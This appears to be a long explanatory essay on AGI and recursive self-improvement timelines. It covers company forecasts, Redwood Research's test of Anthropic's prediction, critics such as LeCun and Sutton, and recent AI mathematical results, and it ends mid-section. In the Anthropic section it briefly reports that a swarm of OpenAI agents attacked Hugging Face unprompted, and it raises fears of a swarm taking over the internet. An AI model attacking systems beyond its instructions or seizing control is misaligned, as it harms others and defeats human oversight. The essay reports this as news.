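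Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is more confident. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI was on course to take over AI research from start to finish. He sees a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*. If the monthly chance is constant over the 30 months from mid-2026, the chance by mid-2027 is 1 − 0.4^(12/30), or about 31%. A system as able as the one in Amodei's essay could presumably build its own successor, so Clark's figure seems low for a co-founder of a company that "expects" powerful AI by early 2027.

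By September Amodei thought the loop was starting to close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. In January he had described a smooth curve. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to, and he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now he wanted companies to slow down, with help from governments.

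Anthropic's chief executive still opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives Anthropic a central part in making AI safer. He argues that when a leading company adopts a good safety practice, recruits and customers start asking its rivals to do the same. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His proposals include asking lawmakers for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to make Anthropic's forecast come true.

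### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his short essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If using ten times the resources raises intelligence by one step, two steps take a hundred times the resources and three take a thousand. He thought the spending would still be worthwhile, because the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and each step is worth far more than the one before.

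In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that takeoff had started. He expected systems that could find new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027. He called the help that AI already gave AI researchers a "larval" version of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't expect such milestones to feel dramatic. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life went on much as before after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test.

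In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called both "plausible", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pachocki described the 2028 system more ambitiously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, but warned that the dates might be quite wrong. The company restated the goal, with different wording each time, in Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* in June 2026 and in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* that September.

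| When | Source | What OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman, in Engadget | "A legitimate AI researcher" |
| October 2025 | Pachocki, in The Decoder | A fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Possibly, AI doing a significant fraction of the research in tandem with OpenAI's staff |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, able to work under human supervision |

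The June version of the goal is by far the weakest, because AI could do a significant fraction of the research while people still chose every project. By some measures, it may do so already. A fully autonomous researcher would be most of the way to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. Anyone checking in March 2028 whether OpenAI has met its goal will have to decide which version the company meant.

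The deadline for the intern goal has already arrived. OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the goal, and Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on September 29, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

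OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each full-time researcher. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output, but the figure compares agents' running time with humans' working time, regardless of the quality of the agents' work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers had much more compute to run them on.

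The evidence on what the agents can do alone is less impressive. They improved between January and July at tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern works under direction, but it suggests that the definition was easy to satisfy. OpenAI also gave no minimum success rate for meeting the goal. Gear Live (2026) thought the numbers were probably accurate but complained that the company had written the definition, taken the measurements and let nobody outside check them.

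OpenAI returned to the subject on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers how agents speed up its research and where their performance is still uneven. Three days later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the new data with popular forecasts, using time horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure inside Google. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

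Some of that gap arises because benchmark tasks are tidy and come with everything the AI needs, while researchers give it messy jobs that depend on what their colleagues know. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as hours of real work in a lab. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research, because an agent that needs correcting every few hours can still save its user a lot of time.

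OpenAI has become more cautious. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it promises to slow down or stop if it has to. Its own data show why slowing one project may not slow the company. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

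### Google DeepMind

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind planned for AI that reaches Level 4 of the company's grid across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assumed that the current approach to building AI would continue and that AI's abilities would not stop at the human level. They were very uncertain about when such AI would arrive but found 2030 plausible. They also thought that AI might speed up AI research enough to set off accelerating progress.

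Their last assumption was that capabilities would rise without large jumps relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. Progress could still be sudden in calendar time. If AI researchers multiplied the research effort by ten, a decade of small steps might fit into a year. The safety plan relies on the steps being small so that what researchers learn from testing their methods on one generation of AI still holds for the next. Researchers also need enough time for this testing, which the assumption doesn't guarantee.

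Demis Hassabis is less sure that the current approach is enough. In late 2025 he suggested that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs comparable to the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He said Google DeepMind splits its effort about evenly between scaling up and inventing new methods. This doesn't flatly contradict the safety paper, which counted new algorithms as part of the current approach, but it means the date of AGI may depend on breakthroughs, which don't arrive on a schedule as new chips do. Even so, by autumn 2026 Hassabis had shortened his earlier forecast of three to five years.

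### Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight, though Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, doubted that language models would ever lead there. Zuckerberg gave no milestones and said little about how Meta would reach superintelligence, focusing more on who would use it. He wrote that other companies wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta wanted to give everyone their own, probably through devices such as glasses.

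Microsoft questions whether AGI should be the goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) for systems that far exceed people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, but have limited autonomy. If Microsoft keeps to this, it could reach superhuman performance in medicine without building what Anthropic and OpenAI mean by AGI. That may be hard to do, because the abilities that make a system good at open-ended research in one field tend to be useful in others.

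China's most explicit staged roadmap comes from Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point for artificial superintelligence. In his first stage, AI learns from human writing. In the second, which he said the industry had reached, it helps people by using tools and acting in the world. In the third, it surpasses people by improving itself. Wu thought this would require AI to learn on its own and to draw on raw data directly from the physical world, because human writing contains only what people have already noticed. The third stage resembles the American companies' feedback loop, but its speed would depend on how quickly data could be collected from places such as factories and cars, as well as on chips.

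Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in July 2024 that he thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime. DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle more than text, and on language itself. He compared mathematics and code to Go, because a computer can check the answers and a system might reach a high level by teaching itself. The American companies give a similar reason for starting with programming. Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

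### What insiders know and what they gain

People inside these companies see results long before anyone else does. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that an internal project called RLSlow first convinced him one night in mid-2023 that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. The public couldn't use one until September 2024, so for more than a year even well-informed outsiders who extrapolated from released chatbots were missing the most important fact about the next generation. Pachocki now reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (quoted in *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*). He may be right, as he was in 2023, because he has seen results that outsiders haven't, but they can't check his forecast because he hasn't published those results.

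The companies also hold the best data on how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues call this share the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and think the companies are best placed to track it. They warn that competition and the fear of regulation could discourage companies from sharing the data. OpenAI has so far been an exception, sharing such data in its posts.

But even people with access to a company's internal results disagree about the timing. A Redwood Research author who looked into Anthropic's forecast knew of nobody at the company besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although many expected it only somewhat later. All of them could see much the same internal results. Those results are most informative about the next model or two, and the hardest part of the forecast is what happens once AI does the research without people, which nobody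 has observed.

The companies' leaders also have money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei warned about the speed of AI, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors will only believe in a market that large if they think AI can do a very large share of the world's work. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Bold forecasts also help with hiring, since many researchers want to work where they think AGI will happen.

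Even a warning can serve a company's interests, because it advertises the power of the product and because a market leader gains if its rivals agree to stop catching up. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* raises this suspicion about Anthropic's call in June for an option to slow down, though it judges the company's leaders sincere. But sincere forecasts from AI companies would still lean early, because people who believe that AGI is near are more likely to found or join such companies.

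These motives are a reason to discount the vaguest claims most. A chief executive can say for years that AGI is close without being proved wrong, but a count of human interventions is harder to distort, particularly one that makes the product look worse. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Gear Live proposes the simpler check of watching whether better models arrive faster than they used to. The closest thing to an outside answer so far is METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, which supports the company insiders' claims.

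### Redwood Research's test of Anthropic's prediction

Redwood Research set out in autumn 2025 to turn Anthropic's prediction into one that could fail. It inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI could do virtually all of the following:

- AI research, without human help and at least about as fast as people would do it
- the remote research work of any one company or lab in most scientific fields
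- white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all of them at once, because there might not be enough compute

Redwood would count the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. AI research should be the easiest to judge, at least for the companies' employees. Anthropic had never given a probability for its forecast, so Redwood assumed about 50%.

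July 2027 is late to learn whether a forecast was right. The only earlier claims Redwood could find from Amodei were about code. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood thought the 90% claim had failed, though the failure was not clear-cut, and Anthropic's figure in June 2026 was still "more than 80 percent".

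So Redwood worked backwards to what 2026 would have to look like. It started from *AI 2027*, where a system of roughly the right ability appears in September 2027, and judged that in October 2025 the real world was about four months behind the story. That left 27 months of the story to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each step could take only about 60% as long as it does in the story.

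| Date | What a prediction of powerful AI by March 2027 would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive and usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as productive; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as productive; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
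| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It expected engineers to be 1.75 times as productive in December 2026 and AI to be close to handling day-long tasks, much as in the table's row for March.

Its main reason was that the timeline was much faster than any trend it knew of would suggest. On METR's trend, AI would be able to complete 16-hour tasks 50% of the time by the end of 2026, and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Redwood guessed that for real tasks inside an AI company, those lengths would be about half as long. Full automation of engineering would require far more than that.

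Redwood argued that AI's help with research wouldn't close the gap in time, because even engineers who worked ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could close the gap, but breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in software engineering seemed to come about once a decade. The gap could also close if the time-horizon curve bent sharply upwards, but this would have to happen within the next two doublings.

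Progress could be delayed even after AI became a very good engineer, because AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones, and the last few missing skills may be the hardest to train. Redwood thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering. It was most troubled by the objection that AI had barely been able to do this kind of work 18 months earlier. A trend with such a short history might not be very reliable, and someone going only by the pace of improvement could reasonably expect automated engineering in another 18 months.

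The prediction is still open in December 2026, and the year has gone better for Anthropic than Redwood expected. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which falls between the table's figures for June and September. They may overestimate how much AI helps them. But the AI Futures Project's November figure for overall progress is a speed-up of 1.7, which Redwood had thought would require engineers to work at ten times their normal speed. Either AI now helps with much more than engineering, or at least one of these numbers is badly wrong.

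AI's ability to work alone has stayed much closer to Redwood's forecast. The table forecasts AI that usually completes many-month tasks by September, but over the summer OpenAI's agents still got human help with most of the half-day tasks they completed. When Amodei proposed speed limits in November, he also assumed that lawmakers could still prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Redwood had decided in advance to raise its estimate for early 2027 to around 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were about three times as productive and AI usually completed multi-week tasks. The evidence for the productivity gain is stronger than the evidence that AI usually completes such tasks. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of research taste puts the superhuman AI researcher, which is a lower bar than powerful AI, in July or September 2027. Anthropic's prediction will therefore probably fail, but it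 may be only months off. In 2025, by contrast, Redwood would say only that powerful AI was "more likely than not" within ten years.

It could be hard to judge whether Anthropic's prediction came true. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would exist, not that anyone would sell it, so a company might have such a system in July 2027 while outsiders were still arguing about it. And if Amodei gets the slowdown he now wants, the deadline could pass because companies held back, and it would be unclear whether Anthropic had been right about the technology.

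## The view that new ideas are needed first

Anthropic and OpenAI expect improved versions of today's methods to produce AI that does AI research. Many other researchers think these methods lack something essential that larger models won't supply. Sarma and colleagues call these researchers paradigm shift advocates. Demis Hassabis is close to this view, saying that one or two breakthroughs may be missing.

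People who hold this view criticise large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next word of human-written text. Few of them reject neural networks as a whole. They disagree about what LLMs lack, and so about which advance would show that AGI was near.

### LeCun on world models and planning

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018, left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs. He argues that LLMs have no reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

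He wants a world model instead, a system that predicts how the world will change after an action. A robot with a good one could compare several ways of clearing a table before moving anything. In an April lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

LeCun's technical argument starts from the difference between words and video. A language has a limited vocabulary, so a model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable anyway. Video generators fill in plausible detail instead. LeCun told the RAISE conference in July that generative models therefore don't work in the real world, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*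 (2026).

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns the earlier part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, and does the same with the later part, y. A predictor, P, then guesses the second list from the first, taking into account any action, a, that happened in between. Training makes this error as small as possible:

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The error is measured between lists of numbers rather than pixels, so the encoder can leave out the leaves. But an encoder that gave every video the same list would have zero error and would have learned nothing, so training also has to make the encoder give different videos different lists. To plan, the system encodes the current scene and the goal, runs the predictor on many possible sequences of actions, and picks the one that should end closest to the goal.

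LeCun says that JEPA models trained on video can already flag physically impossible events. He also thinks there is plenty of data. The internet's public text totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in four years, at about 1.7 megabytes a second for 11 waking hours a day. The comparison shows that video is abundant, but not that intelligence needs it, since people born blind receive almost none of this data and still reason well.

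In October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. It starts from an earlier observation that vision and language models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. LeCun and Balestriero trained a small JEPA on the text accompanying 940 million web images and measured how closely its representations matched those of vision models. The JEPA scored 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, the best language model they tested. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, points out that the language model is 660 times as big as the JEPA.

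The result supports LeCun's claim that the training method matters as well as the scale. It is weak evidence about the path to AGI, because resembling a vision model doesn't show what a system can do, and text that accompanies images should produce such a resemblance more easily than ordinary prose. LeCun's plan also has a large gap. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) points out that he leaves to future work how the system should break a complex task into subgoals. A robot that can predict the effect of each movement still needs to know that cooking dinner starts with checking the fridge. LLM agents already do some of this planning in words, although not reliably.

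### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on it, want AI to learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly this way. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that AI is close to exhausting what it can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

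Silver's favourite evidence comes from games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. A chatbot learns first from human writing and then from people's ratings of its answers. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, explains that human raters might have marked AlphaGo's move down. But AI companies now also train their models on problems where a computer checks the answer, so a correct answer gets credit even if it looks strange.

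Sutton's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks AI systems should never stop learning. His "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any fixed model, however large, is an approximation that goes out of date. He estimates that LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

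A network that keeps learning tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved. *The Oak Architecture*, his outline of a design, gives each weight in the network its own step size, which sets how much the weight changes after an error. The system would learn these step sizes, so weights that hold settled knowledge could change slowly while others adapt. It would also create its own subtasks and concepts, and use a world model to plan with them.

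Sutton therefore wants world models as much as LeCun does, but he wants agents to build them while pursuing goals, with every part of the agent still learning. He has founded Oak Lab in Toronto to try this approach. The lab eventually aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. He says in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* that today's deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" before it can support such goals.

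Companies can partly avoid the problem by retraining models often and letting agents keep notes, which may be enough for many jobs. But notes work less well for skills, just as it is hard to learn the violin from written instructions.

### Chollet, Marcus, Karpathy and Sutskever

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. A model that has practised a million kinds of problem may do well on all of them and still be bad at the next kind. He designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently systems learn. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December of that year OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power, and Chollet accepted that it could adapt to tasks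 it hadn't seen. He released a harder version in March 2025, on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% less than a year later. A third version uses small games that come without instructions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks alone will never reason reliably, and he wants hybrid systems that combine them with explicit rules and symbols. He has emphasised a June 2025 study in which Apple researchers gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models broke down at around eight discs, which take at least 255 moves to solve. A short program can solve the puzzle for any number of discs, and a model that writes and runs one gets the right answer. Marcus counts this as support for his view, and in July 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated hybrids.

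Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said models lacked, among other things, continual learning, so once a conversation ended they forgot what the user had taught them. He also criticised reinforcement learning as companies practise it, because a model may work for hours on a problem and get a single right-or-wrong signal at the end. Training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones.

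Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel a month later that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. In his analogy, more training makes models more like the first student. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. He expected it to take five to 20 years to develop a system that could learn like a person.

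Two of these critics partly revised their views in 2026. In May 2025 LeCun had said that scaling up LLMs would never produce human-level AI, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. He still thinks so, but in October 2026 he said that, except in mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Karpathy had found coding agents of little use for his own project in autumn 2025, but in January 2026 he wrote that agents did about 80% of his coding, up from 20% two months earlier. He changed his mind about coding, which has little bearing on continual learning.

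### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence for this view is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, whose panel on the future of AI research reported in March 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

"Current approaches" could mean at least three things. If it means training the same kind of LLM on more text, the AI companies would mostly agree with the 76% of respondents, because they also rely on reinforcement learning, tools and new algorithms. If it also includes those methods, the result contradicts the companies' forecasts. If it means neural networks in general, even LeCun and Sutskever might side with the minority. Many respondents probably had the first meaning in mind, because reasoning models had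 been publicly available for only about six months when the panel reported.

The word "scaling" causes a similar problem, because a researcher who expected a new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence that most of these researchers thought something was missing, but not of how long they thought it would take to find.

### Who would do the work

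If AGI needs a new idea, the owner of the most chips may not be the first to think of it. This view gives a central role to academic groups, individual researchers and new companies that bet on other methods. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls these companies "neolabs". Many of their founders used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Company | Founder | Bet | Funding |
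|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | LeCun | World models built with JEPA | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion, at a $5 billion valuation |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever | Research on generalisation | $3 billion by January 2026 |
| Oak Lab | Sutton and Khurram Javed | Agents that never stop learning | Not disclosed |

LeCun says AMI Labs has deliberately avoided the US west coast because he thinks companies there can't stop working on LLMs for fear of falling behind. He left Meta partly because it reorganised its AI work in 2025 to catch up on LLMs.

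The three amounts in the table add up to a little over $5 billion. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, about 60 times as much. A good idea can be cheap to develop, so the neolabs could still be right. But a company with far more chips could copy the idea once it was known, and Google DeepMind already devotes about half its effort to new methods.

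The critics have interests too. The neolabs raise money by telling investors that LLMs won't be enough, just as AI companies raise it by telling them that AGI is close. *AI for the Real World*, one of the friendlier profiles of LeCun, is by Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs. Academics can't afford the largest training runs, so they have reason to hope that ideas matter more than computing power.

### The mathematical results of 2026

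Mathematics is a strong test of the claim that AI only recombines what people already know, because the training data can't contain a proof of an open problem. Three results from 2026 are the most relevant.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

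The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture says that another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

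*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built many other results: that deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero requires about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network requires about n³. The paper lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps if nothing else changes, so it has little practical use, but it removes a barrier that many experts believed in. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

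Experts disagreed widely about how far AI would get in mathematics. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

| Predicted limit | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI can imitate but not make real discoveries (Sutton) | Has fallen in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
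| AI built on LLMs can't go beyond human knowledge (Silver) | Has fallen in the same fields, partly through Silver's own method |
| AI can't work out unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples (Chollet) | Has fallen on the first two versions of ARC |
| AI can't make the conceptual leaps that a new kind of AI would need (a position Sarma and colleagues describe) | Much weaker, though mathematics isn't AI research |
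| AI can't match a child at unfamiliar physical tasks (LeCun) | Still stands |
| A model can't keep learning new skills on the job (Sutton, Karpathy) | Untouched by the mathematical results |

Sutton could fairly reply that he meant pure imitation, and that models trained to find correct answers now do more than imitate. But those models still started from human text, so the results count against his belief that AI needs a new foundation before it can discover anything.

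### Why checking makes such a difference

The critics' best reply is that mathematics and code are special. LeCun attributes LLMs' success in these fields to their predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). That can't be quite right, since nobody could have predicted a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. A better explanation is that the answers are easy to check. The Jacobian counterexample takes minutes to check. The other two proofs took experts longer, but even a long proof either works or doesn't, and nobody has to wait a year for events to settle the question.

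Redwood Research has the most useful measurements of this effect. It found that time horizons were 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's standard set. The author had expected a factor of four. He estimated that, as of March, the horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years of human work, though it was much shorter at 90% reliability.

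A simple model shows how checking could have such a large effect. Suppose an agent has a constant chance *h* of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of getting through *t* hours is e^(−ht), so its 50% time horizon is ln 2 ÷ *h*. If it becomes able to write tests that let it find and repair 19 of every 20 mistakes, but is otherwise no cleverer, *h* falls to a twentieth of its old value and the horizon becomes 20 times as long.

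Checking also helps during training, because a company can reward correct answers automatically. To separate the two effects, Redwood's author compares three kinds of task: those the AI can check as it works, those only the company can check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If he is right, the AI's ability to check its own work matters more than the training signal, and better training alone won't extend the gains in mathematics to fields such as management or biology.

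His own experiments also suggest this. On two software projects that would have taken people three to 30 years of work, his agents completed what looked like three to 12 months' worth, although the code was poor. On a difficult but easily checked AI research task, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, so they mostly tinkered. In safety research that was harder to check, their main weakness was judgement, which he thought was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

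He still shortened his timelines, raising his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%. Only a modest part of that research is easy to check, but he thought very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot anyway. So LeCun could be right about robots even if AI takes over much of the work at AI companies.

### What would decide the matter

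Sarma and colleagues would look for evidence in training runs costing $10 billion or more. If the resulting models did well on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps, that would favour the view that scaling is enough. If they stayed unreliable despite the extra compute, the case for new ideas would be stronger. But such models will also contain new methods, so each side could credit the result to whatever it already believed in.

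Tests of particular abilities would be more informative. To test judgement, somebody could give AI systems and experienced researchers the same budget and let each choose a year's experiments. Other experts would then assess the results without knowing who had chosen the experiments. P-Zero Research's preliminary finding that Opus 5 matched experts in research taste is a start, but it covers tasks with checkable answers. To test continual learning, a company could put an agent in an ordinary job for six months without retraining it, and see whether it needed less correction in the last month than in the first. LeCun's claim is the easiest to test, by putting a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

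If an LLM-based system passed the first two tests, that would undermine most of the critics' argument. Failure would support their argument, but it wouldn't show that people have to supply the missing idea. The systems that found a new approach to the 3SUM problem might also find a better way for AI to learn, particularly if a small experiment could show that it worked. LeCun and Sutton could then be right about what is missing but wrong about who will find it or how long that will take.

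## The view that adoption, not invention, sets the pace

AI companies and their critics argue about which advances AI still needs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say the speed at which people can put AI to use matters more. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving fast. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

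Their view therefore doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the next month, they objected that one weak release was no evidence for their view, just as a breakthrough would be no evidence against it.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan separate three processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and the abilities that come with them. Innovation turns those abilities into products. Diffusion, as they use the word, is the spread of the technology through organisations and the economy once there is a product to use. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

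| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Products have to work reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each customer | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

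Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that invention is slower than it looks. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. But they say their conclusion would hold even if AI research could go arbitrarily fast.

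### Why a capable AI may not be a useful product

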